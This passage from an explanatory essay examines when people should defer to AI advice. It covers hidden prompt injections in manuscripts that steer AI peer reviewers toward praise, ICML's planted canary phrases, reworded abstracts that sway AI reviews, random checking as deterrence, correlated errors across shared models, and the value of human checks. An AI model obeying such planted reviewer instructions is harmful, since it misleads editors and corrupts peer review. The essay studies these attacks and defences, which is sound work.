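In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 such papers. Fifteen asked in a few sentences for praise, acceptance or both. The other three outlined the whole review, including the trivial weaknesses it should mention. Lin treats 18 as a lower bound, because authors could include the instruction in the copy they send to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Lin also cites research in which inserted text raised AI review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own trial, hidden instructions made no difference when the user asked the AI for critical comments, so the chance of misleading the AI depends partly on the reviewer's request.

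The trick works only if reviewers pass on what the AI writes, and some do. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested this in 2026 by hiding its own instruction in every submitted paper. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instruction told any language model to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, submitted by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. In trials beforehand, most models had followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

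The 1% is a minimum, since the method mainly catches people who paste in an AI's review without changing it. An author's chance of getting such a reviewer may still be low, but adding a hidden sentence takes almost no effort, so even a small expected gain makes it worthwhile if nobody punishes it.

Some authors Nikkei Asia contacted disagreed about whether they had done wrong. An associate professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. KAIST said it had not known about the instructions, did not tolerate them and would draw up guidelines on using AI. A professor at Waseda University in Tokyo defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Lin answers that a trap for lazy reviewers doesn't need to ask for praise, and ICML's later trap did not ask for it.

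In a statement on its *Publication Ethics* page, ICML called hiding instructions to AI reviewers in papers scientific misconduct, even though its 2025 rules already prohibited reviewers from using AI to write reviews. It compared the instructions to bribes, which are wrong to offer even though reviewers are not supposed to accept them. ICML found a handful of cases among the papers it had accepted in 2025 but did not reject them, because the conference was about a week away. Its later rules, in *Peer-review Ethics*, allow it to reject every submission by anyone listed as an author on such a paper, including co-authors who did not know about the instruction.

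The practice has continued. Lin found no cases in peer-reviewed journals in July 2025, but *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Taylor & Francis journal printed an article telling AI reviewers to "avoid mentioning any negative aspects". The publisher retracted the article in November for breaching editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a preprint with a subtler instruction, which asked for a "balanced but ultimately good review". A reviewer would have less reason to suspect such a review than one containing only praise.

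Authors may not need hidden text to influence an AI reviewer. Gal (2026) shows in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rewording a paper's abstract, without changing the science, can be enough. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI had originally recommended rejection. It took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper, and was hard to tell from ordinary editing. It also raised the AI's confidence in its reviews, which matters if that confidence is used to decide which reviews a person should check.

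### Checking at random

Suppose an attacker gains 1 unit if an attack goes unnoticed and loses 9 if someone catches it. Every attack misleads the AI, and the user follows the AI unless she checks the case. Her checks catch half of the attacks she looks at. If she checks a share c of all cases, chosen at random, she catches an attack with probability c/2, and the attacker's expected gain is

(1 − c/2) × 1 − (c/2) × 9 = 1 − 5c

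The gain falls to zero when c is 0.2, so checking one case in five removes the incentive to attack, and checking slightly more gives the attacker an expected loss.

| Share of cases checked | Chance of catching an attack | Attacker's gain if the penalty is 9 | Attacker's gain if there is no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 10% | 0 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 15% | −0.5 | 0.85 |
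| All | 50% | −4 | 0.5 |

Random checks can improve accuracy by discouraging attacks, even when they add more errors than they correct. In the running example, a checker who reviewed a random 20,000 of the 100,000 cases would see about 200 of the AI's 1,000 errors and correct 100 of them. If she also wrongly overrode 1% of the correct answers she reviewed, she would add 198 errors, for a net increase of 98. Her final answers would still be more accurate than if she had never checked, provided the checks discouraged more than 98 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

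The 20,000 checks could instead go to the cases where the AI is least sure. That should catch more chance errors, because models tend to be somewhat less confident when they are wrong. But it wouldn't deter an attacker who can make the AI confidently wrong, because nobody would check those cases and the attacker's expected gain would stay at 1. Gal's reworded abstracts raised the AI's confidence along with its scores, and KataGo stayed confident until just before it lost to the loop attack.

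Targeted checks can deter attackers who have less control over the AI's confidence. If more than one attack in five leaves the AI unsure, and the user checks every unsure case, attackers lose on average. A user who doesn't know how much control attackers have can check the unsure cases and a random fifth of the rest. In the running example, if the AI is unsure on 20,000 cases, this takes 36,000 checks.

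The choice of which cases to check has to be unpredictable. If someone checks every fifth case, an attacker can use the other four. In their 2025 paper, Fan and colleagues suggest that a driverless car could compare its camera's reading of the road with its map at random moments, so that an attacker can't predict when it will trust an altered sign, but they have not tested the idea.

The calculation also assumes that attackers know about the checks and weigh them against the prize, but real people may do neither. ICML's hidden phrases were public knowledge for almost the whole review period, yet hundreds of reviewers still submitted reviews that contained them. Some may not have heard about the phrases, and others may have thought nobody would act on them.

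### When nobody can punish the attacker

An anonymous attacker faces no penalty for getting caught, so the expected gain becomes 1 − c/2, which is still 0.9 when the user checks one case in five. Even if she checks every case, the gain is 0.5, and an attacker who fails can try again until an attack succeeds, which would take two attempts on average. Her checks still stop some attacks, but they no longer discourage attackers from trying.

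Without a penalty, an attack loses on average only if it costs more than 1 − c/2. The simulated attacker in the study by Lu and colleagues weighed the cost of each attack against the loss of trust it would cause. When attacks cost little, it did about as well as attacking every time, and when they cost a lot, it did about as well as never attacking. A system that has to accept input from strangers could ask for a deposit or proof of identity, which would give attackers something to lose.

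Editors are in a better position because authors put their names on their papers. Lin argues that rules without clear penalties won't deter determined people. ICML threatens to reject all of an author's submissions, a much larger penalty than being reported to its board, which authors faced in 2025. But penalties don't deter everyone. In *prompt injection*, a collection of posts on the news site Techdirt, Masnick and Moody describe a plaintiff without a lawyer who hid instructions to AI tools in court filings and hid more after the court noticed.

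Large penalties also make false accusations more harmful. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for another AI conference, NeurIPS, recommended rejecting a paper because he thought its authors had hidden instructions in it. The organisers had inserted them to catch reviewers who used AI, and Auer withdrew his objection after finding similar text in a second paper. ICML reduced the risk of false accusations by using random phrases and having a person inspect every match. It estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

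### People can be deceived too

Attackers fooled people long before anyone used AI for advice. A dishonest author can bribe a reviewer, and a forged scan can mislead a radiologist who works without AI. *Vulnerabilities of human decision making* (Dezfouli, 2020) describes a way to build adversaries that steer people's choices by controlling the rewards they receive. So showing that an attacker can exploit a person who follows an AI is not enough to show that the person should stop following it.

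The relevant comparison is between the person with the AI and the person alone. Let h be the chance that an attack misleads the person when she works alone, and o the chance that she gives the wrong answer even though the AI has resisted the attack. With the AI, the attack succeeds with probability

m × f + (1 − m) × o

Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time when she decides alone (h) and mislead the AI 40% of the time (m). If she always follows the AI, attacks succeed 40% of the time, so she is worse off than she would be alone. If she follows only half of its wrong answers and rejects 10% of its correct ones, attacks succeed 26% of the time, and she is slightly better off than alone. If m is only 10%, always following the AI cuts the success rate to 10%, even though attackers know that she will.

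For hidden white text, h is zero, since a reviewer who reads the paper herself never sees it. Using an AI therefore creates a new weakness. But a skilfully reworded abstract can also sway people, and the AI might be more or less easily swayed than they are.

An AI that is harder to fool than a person may still not protect the people who defer to it, because it may attract more attacks. If attacks succeed against the AI a third as often but there are three times as many of them, the user gains nothing. Someone offering a bribe has to find a reviewer who will take the money and keep quiet, but the same hidden sentence can work on every reviewer who uses a vulnerable model.

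## Many decision-makers relying on one model

Premise 6 of the track-record argument is that your choice does not affect how other people fare. When many people follow the same AI, this premise can be false even if each of them would make more errors without the AI.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have to answer the same question, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, about 10 hospitals will be wrong, give or take 3. If they all use the answer from one model that errs 1% of the time, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are wrong, and otherwise all of them are right.

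| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals that are wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no hospital is wrong | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are wrong | Practically zero | 1% |

The hospitals would fail simultaneously only if they faced the same question because of a common cause, such as a new virus or a faulty software update. If they used the same model on unrelated patients, about 10 hospitals would still be wrong, but the errors would occur in different places at different times. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, for example, alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose across 24 hospitals within weeks.

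Someone who cares only about the average number of errors has no reason to prefer either column. Correlation between errors matters only when losses grow faster than the number of failures, when people harmed by an error need a second chance elsewhere, or when independent judgements would have revealed the error.

### Losses that grow faster than the number of failures

A hospital that fails can send its patients to a neighbour, but not if the neighbour has failed too, so harm can grow faster than the number of failures. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of failing, and the total harm is the square of the number that fail. An average of 10 hospitals fail whether or not they share a model. But the expected harm is about 110 units if they fail independently, and 10,000 if they share a model and all fail together.

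If one bank's model recommends selling a kind of loan, other banks can buy, but if every bank's model recommends selling, the price collapses. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) quotes the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who argue that lenders' methods of assessing credit had grown alike before the financial crisis and failed together when the economy changed.

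Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of failures. If a thousand hospitals make the same mistake on the same day, they will probably notice it sooner than ten scattered hospitals would, and one correction to the model will fix it everywhere.

### Second chances

A patient whose doctor wrongly tells her that she is healthy can get a second opinion at another hospital. If each hospital misses her illness 1 time in 100 and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1 in 10,000. If both run the same model on the same scan, the chance is still 1 in 100, because both make the same errors.

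Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker a person deals with fails that person. They compare its rate with chance by dividing the observed rate by the product of the decision-makers' individual failure rates. If two banks each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, we would expect both to reject the same 1% by chance. If both reject the same 5%, the measure is 5.

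To test whether shared training data raises this figure, they trained models for several prediction tasks on loan records and US census data. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from different people's records from the same source. Sharing usually made the models fail the same individuals more often while their accuracy stayed nearly identical, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The pattern was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares groups could miss it.

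Sharing a large pre-trained model had less consistent effects. When Bommasani and colleagues built classifiers for photographs of celebrities, those with no shared starting model failed the same people most often. The researchers suspect that the classifiers built on a shared model avoided some quirks of the celebrity photographs because that model was trained on much broader data.

The standard example of this harm is a job applicant whom every employer rejects because they all use the same software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that this example is misleading. If three people apply for two jobs and both employers use the same ranking, the employer who hires first takes the top candidate and the other takes the runner-up. One person ends up without a job, just as when the employers rank candidates differently. With a fixed number of jobs, a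 shared ranking can change who misses out but not how many people do.

Their argument is convincing for jobs, but it depends on scarcity. A hospital that diagnoses one patient correctly does not have to misdiagnose another, so shared errors can leave more patients without a correct diagnosis from anyone. Loans are an intermediate case, because a bank can lend to more people if it finds more good borrowers.

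### Errors that independent judgements would reveal

Suppose two hospitals judge the same yes-or-no cases independently, each with a 1% error rate. They will disagree on about 2% of cases, and 99% of each hospital's errors will be among them. Staff who re-examine only those cases will look at nearly all the errors. Two hospitals that use the same model never disagree, so their staff can't find errors this way.

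Uniform decisions can also prevent people from collecting the evidence that would expose a mistake. If all 1,000 hospitals give the treatment that one model recommends, nobody finds out whether another treatment works better. Hedden and Raghavan consider this loss of information a stronger objection to monoculture than exclusion from jobs, because a shared algorithm tends to favour candidates whose abilities are more certain. But they also note that discrimination may be easier to detect when a single algorithm determines every outcome.

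### When a better ranking makes both firms hire worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even without a sudden shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm uses a ranking made either by its own staff or by an algorithm. The staff rankings are independent of each other, while the algorithm gives both firms the same list and is more accurate than the staff. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

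The theorem needs two conditions. Let π and σ be independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the true values of the candidates whom π ranks first and second. Kleinberg and Raghavan call the following condition a preference for the first position:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

This means that when the two rankings disagree about the top candidate, π's first choice is better on average than its second. So a firm that hires second prefers an independent ranking to an equally accurate copy of its rival's. With the copy, it always gets the second choice on the list because its rival has taken the first, whereas an independent ranking lets it hire its own first choice whenever the two lists disagree at the top.

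The other condition, a preference for weaker competition, holds if the firm that hires second gets a better candidate on average when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that however accurate the staff are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt, whatever its rival does, but that leaves both firms with worse hires than if neither had adopted it. The proof has four steps:

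1. If the rival uses its own staff, the algorithm is more accurate and just as independent, so the firm should adopt it.
2. If the rival uses the algorithm, adopting it brings accuracy but costs independence. An algorithm no better than the staff isn't worth it, while a nearly perfect one is. Somewhere in between is an accuracy at which the firm breaks even.
3. At that point, a firm that joins its rival on the algorithm does as well as a firm that relies on its staff against a rival with the algorithm. But the latter does worse than it would against a rival that relied on its staff, because of the preference for weaker competition. So both firms do worse with the algorithm than they would if neither used it.
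4. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly gains by adopting it, and both are still worse off than before it existed.

In a small example, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings that always meets both conditions. In this model, each wrongly ordered pair of candidates multiplies a ranking's probability by a constant factor, here 0.5 for the staff and 0.46 for the algorithm. The staff then rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

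| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

In both columns, the firm does better with the algorithm. If both firms therefore adopt it, each gets 1.236, which is less than the 1.241 each would have got if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

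The loss in this example is only about 0.5%, and it occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the algorithm does better, both firms gain from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example with a loss of about 4%. They also describe a different standard model of rankings in which sharing causes no loss, and conditions under which a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution mainly about algorithms that are slightly better than the people they replace. An AI that makes a fifth as many errors as a person may be well outside the range where the paradox occurs.

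### How large the loss can be

Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could get. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that the best total value the firms could achieve is at most twice what they get when each chooses its ranking in its own interest and no firm would gain by switching. This holds for any number of firms and any number of rankings, shared or private.

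The proof starts with the people the firms would hire in the best arrangement. If a firm's rivals hire people worth at least half of that group's value, the total is at least half the best. Otherwise, at least half of that value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and each firm could get its share by switching to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms together must already be hiring at least half the best total.

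They also show that no smaller limit is possible. Suppose there are two good candidates of almost equal value among a vast number of worthless ones. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and the rest in random order, while another puts both good candidates near the top. With many firms, each does best using the first ranking, and together they hire only one of the two good candidates.

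The limit of two requires that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one. If the wrong order can be up to r times as likely as the right one, the limit becomes 1 + r², which is about 2.6 when r is 1.25 and 5 when r is 2. If there is no restriction on how rankings can be wrong, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

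This is reassuring for hiring as long as the shared ranking is sound for every kind of candidate. A model that consistently underrates a rare group of good candidates does not meet this condition. The limit also holds only when the total loss is the sum of the firms' losses, so it does not apply to the 1,000 hospitals, where harm grows with the square of the number of failures.

### How alike different models' errors are

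Decision-makers who choose different AI systems may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using more than 350 language models and multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

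Models from the same company were more alike, and so were more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

Shared errors of this kind are hard to detect by comparing answers. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers in place of the answer key. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

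They also simulated hiring with 20 language models and real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest for a job. If 20 firms chose at random and independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all 20 used one model, 75% would get none. When the firms used different models, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. Some of them may have been poor candidates, so the 20% may not all be error.

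Kim and colleagues then gave each firm one vacancy and let applicants choose among their offers, and some of the results favoured monoculture. Applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred when all firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates received many offers. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people who could send out many applications. The firms hired the best-qualified people most reliably when each used a recent, accurate model, even though those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones. Accuracy therefore mattered more than diversity for the quality of hires, but the newest models tested date from 2024, and the results may differ for later ones.

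Forecasts of world events have a similar problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had already resolved. Spiro measured the error on each question as the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

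If k forecasters have equally variable errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Averaging three equally accurate forecasters with independent errors removes two-thirds of the error variance. Averaging three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 removes about 15%, so consulting all three is only slightly better than consulting one.

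Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because some of the correlation is built into this measure of error. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors because they faced the same outcomes.

Spiro tested whether people had begun to copy the models, using 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than would be expected from the human forecasts moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the three models, so they had little reason to copy them. People who forecast less well may defer more.

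### What counts as too much agreement

Two models may both get a question wrong because they share a weakness or because the question is hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that estimates of monoculture depend on how the researcher separates these causes.

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Half are easy, and both models always get them right. Half are hard, and each model gets them right half the time, independently of the other. Each model is 75% accurate, so a baseline that ignores difficulty predicts that both will be wrong on about 63 questions (0.25 × 0.25 × 1,000). But both will be wrong on about 125, so the models will look correlated even though neither influenced the other and they share no flaw.

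Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, using a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement generally shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

But this method can also hide real monoculture, because it infers each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, they found almost no excess agreement, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

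They concluded that the leaderboard with mostly open models had some monoculture, because its models clustered more by developer and model family than by subject strength. They could not tell whether the other leaderboard did.

The baseline matters less to people harmed by the errors than to those trying to prevent the harm. A patient whose illness every model misses is no better off because her case was difficult. But the remedy depends on why the models fail together. A model built differently could help if they share a flaw, but if the scan doesn't contain enough information, the hospital needs another kind of test.

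### Groups missing from shared data

Firms that train separate models on the same data can still get the same cases wrong. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how often all k such models are wrong about the same person.

Their worst case is a rare group that the data happen to leave out. If the group makes up a share p of the population, a random sample of n people will include none of its members with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose banks train lending models on the same records, and one good borrower in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual pattern of income. If the records leave the group out, they contain no evidence that its members repay their loans, and every bank may reject these borrowers with almost no effect on its average accuracy.

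| Records in the shared data | Chance that the group is missing |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,300 | 10% |
| 4,600 | 1% |
| 6,900 | 0.1% |

Each tenfold reduction in the chance that all the models fail a person takes another 2,300 records. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data has to grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ) to reduce this chance to γ, whatever the training method.

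Training more models on the same records does not help, but collecting more records does. If five banks collected 1,000 records each, the chance that all five would miss the group would fall to 0.7% (0.37⁵). If they pooled the 5,000 records, that chance would be the same, but each bank would miss the group only 0.7% of the time instead of 37%, whether the banks used one model or five. This assumes that one example is enough to learn from.

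Separate models help more when errors come from chance in training, such as the random numbers a model starts with, because training again on the same data may produce a model that gets the case right. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the chance that all k models are wrong falls exponentially as k grows. They also describe an idealised setting in which two models, each trained on a separate half of the data, are less likely to both fail than a single model trained on all of it is to fail.

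### Common models in finance

Financial regulators worry about correlated errors because many firms failing at once can do much more damage than the same number failing at different times. In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, an article for the European Central Bank, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) warned that widespread use of AI might lead more firms to make the same trades, known as herding, and cause market prices to move together more.

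In December 2025 the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system, published a report on AI. The report (ESRB 2025) lists AI's externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than the decision-maker. In a shorter note, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) explain that they studied AI despite great uncertainty about its economic effects, because its use is growing fast and finance tends to adopt new technology intensively.

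In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, told the G20 governments that firms should prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). He was mainly concerned about cyberattacks, which can disable a shared system, rather than bad advice from a shared model. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes 2026) reported that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

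EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* describes research that the ECB published in November 2026. The research found that banks and asset managers that use the same technology can face shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, such as credit scoring and fraud detection. The researchers called for better data on who uses which AI, stronger oversight of critical providers and changes to market safeguards. Better data would be a useful start, since a regulator can't estimate how many banks would fail together without knowing which banks depend on which model.

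### Who would pay for diversity

Suppose the 1,000 hospitals can also use a second model that errs 1.2% of the time, independently of the first. If half the hospitals switch to it, the average number of failures rises from 10 to 11. But if harm grows with the square of the number of failures, expected harm falls from 10,000 units to about 5,560, because the two halves seldom fail together.

Each hospital has little reason to switch. Its own patients would get a less accurate model, while nearly all the benefit would go to patients elsewhere. If only one hospital switched, a failure of the first model would still affect the other 999. So the fact that others use the same model is seldom a good reason for a doctor to override it when deciding about one patient.

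The hiring example has the same structure. If both firms use the algorithm and one of them goes back to relying on its staff, the average value of its hire falls by 0.007, while its rival's rises by 0.041. The rival could profitably pay it to keep relying on its staff. Two firms might make such a deal, but among hundreds, each would prefer to let others pay.

An organisation that bears the losses of many users has a stronger incentive to use a second model. A national health service that runs all 1,000 hospitals would gain from assigning the second model to half of them, and so might an insurer that covers them all. Where no such organisation exists, a government could fund a second model or require the largest users not to depend on a single one. The funding would also have to pay for separate data, since a second model trained on the same records could miss the same groups.

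Hedden and Raghavan suggest a way to make diversity among algorithms attractive to each decision-maker. A provider could combine several different algorithms into one, called an ensemble, for every decision-maker to use. They argue that an ensemble can do at least as well as the same algorithms used separately, and often better, though they are unsure whether building one is practical. If three models each err independently on 1% of yes-or-no questions, their majority vote is wrong only 0.03% of the time, so every hospital would want such a system for its own patients.

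The 0.03% figure assumes that the three models' errors are independent, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that real models' errors are far from independent. All 1,000 hospitals would still fail together whenever the ensemble failed, but with independent errors, expected harm would fall to about 300 units, compared with 5,560 when half the hospitals use each model.

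## What a human check adds when the AI is better than the checker

Hospitals that all rely on one model can also protect themselves by having people check its answers. Whether the checks are worth having depends on six quantities:

- e, the AI's error rate
- k, the checker's catch rate
- f, the checker's false-override rate
- M, the cost of an AI error that nobody corrects
- W, the cost of a wrong override
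- r, the cost of checking one case

The average value of checking a case is

V = ekM − (1 − e)fW − r

The first term is the harm the checker prevents, the next is the harm she causes, and the last is the price of her time. If her time is free, checking pays when

M/W > (1 − e)f / (ek)

Suppose an AI errs on 0.1% of cases, and a checker catches 20% of its errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct answers. In 100,000 cases, she corrects 20 of the AI's 100 errors and adds 999 new ones. Her checks do more good than harm only if a missed error is more than about 50 times as bad as a wrong override. The table shows how this ratio changes with the AI's error rate if the checker's catch and override rates stay the same.

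| AI's error rate | Errors corrected in 100,000 cases | Errors added | Ratio M/W needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 900 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 200 | 990 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 999 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 1,000 | 500 |

A ratio of 50 is plausible in some settings. If the AI misses a cancer, the patient may die, whereas wrongly questioning a clean report may lead only to a second scan. But if the checker overrides a correct report of cancer, she misses a cancer too. A hospital can keep W low by letting checkers question only clean reports.

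The checker's time can matter more than her mistakes. If each check counts as much as a twentieth of a wrong override, checking 100,000 cases counts as much as 5,000 wrong overrides. At an error rate of 0.1%, this raises the ratio needed to justify checking from 50 to 300.

### Checking only the doubtful cases

Suppose a warning signal flags 1% of the cases, and half of the AI's errors are among them. The AI errs on 50 of the 1,000 flagged cases, or 5%. The same checker corrects 10 of those errors and introduces 9.5 new ones, so she breaks even when a missed error is about 0.95 times as bad as a wrong override. If we include the cost of her time, she breaks even when a missed error is about 6 times as bad, compared with 300 times if she checks every case.

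The other 50 errors are spread over 99,000 unflagged cases. If she checked those too, she would correct 10 more errors and add about 990, so checking them is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 99 times as bad as a wrong override, even without counting her time.

The formula also gives the error rate below which checking stops being worthwhile. Setting V to zero gives

q = (fW + r) / (kM + fW)

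If a missed error is 50 times as bad as a wrong override and the checker is the same as before, q is about 0.6%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends saying that a kind of task needs no review only after auditing about 3/q examples without finding an error. That would be about 500 audits here, and they would need to be more thorough than the ordinary checks, which miss 80% of errors.

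### What checkers add in practice

Research on combining people with AI gives little support to the idea that a human check usually helps. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 studies and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, according to *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on using AI agents in companies. People were more likely to add something when they were better than the AI to begin with.

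*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with groups of human raters on questions about facts, specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions and the raters' majority answer on 49.9%. The majority answer was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so the raters correctly answered about 29% of those the model got wrong. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the committees were right in 36.7% of the cases Sonnet got wrong.

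Shi and colleagues also had some of their 416 raters answer with help from an AI. In one form of help, the model listed its three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each. The table shows what would happen in both studies if the human answer replaced the AI's whenever the two differed. Some figures are calculated from the published rates.

| Human raters | Share of questions where people would correct the AI | Share where people would spoil a right answer | Ratio M/W needed |
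|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, no AI help | 8.9% | 28% | 3.1 |
| Shi and colleagues, no AI help | 12.7% | 15.5% | 1.2 |
| Shi and colleagues, three suggested answers | 7.1% | 10.7% | 1.5 |

With the suggestions, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 percentage points on questions it got right. Their overall accuracy barely changed (62.5% without the suggestions and 61.7% with them), so it did not show that the raters had become much less useful as a check. Including the right answer among the suggestions did not help much. On a set of questions about whether a model was lying, when the model's top choice was wrong, raters who picked one of the suggestions chose the correct one only 11% of the time.

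The other form of help, in which a model divided each question into parts and filled in most of them, lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions the model got wrong. The committees also spotted fewer unsafe plans by AI agents with either form of help (81.2% and 84.9%) than without help (89.7%). Shi and colleagues warn that these are observational comparisons between groups of ratings, so they don't prove that the help caused the drop. But a drop is what we would expect if people copied the model's errors.

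Xu and colleagues tried to use human judgment only where it would help, by comparing people's confidence with the model's. The best rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to tell whether this gain was real. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right, yet these included some of the questions where people could help most. For example, people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at spotting sabotage hidden in routine operations.

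The best result comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025), in which an AI and groups of human raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by a language model were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the raters' majority answer was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on only 60.5% and the raters on 71.3%. Using the raters' answers for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters could see search results and quotations the AI had collected, but not its verdict. Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning made raters less accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

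People therefore removed more than a quarter of the errors of an AI that was better than they were. But they did so by deciding the cases where they were more accurate than the AI, which its confidence happened to identify. By calculation, those 280 sentences were 15% of the cases and contained about 47% of the AI's errors. That signal is much weaker than the one in the imagined example, where 1% of cases contained half the errors. It was useful because the AI still made many errors. If an AI erred on 0.1% of sentences, checking would be worthwhile only with a far more precise signal.

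By a later round, individual raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. Sending them the doubtful sentences still helped, but showing them the AI's evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing them its verdict and confidence made them worse.

### Why catch rates fall as AI improves

The first table assumed that the checker always catches 20% of errors. If her catch rate falls to 10% as the AI improves, the required ratio doubles. There are several reasons to expect such a fall.

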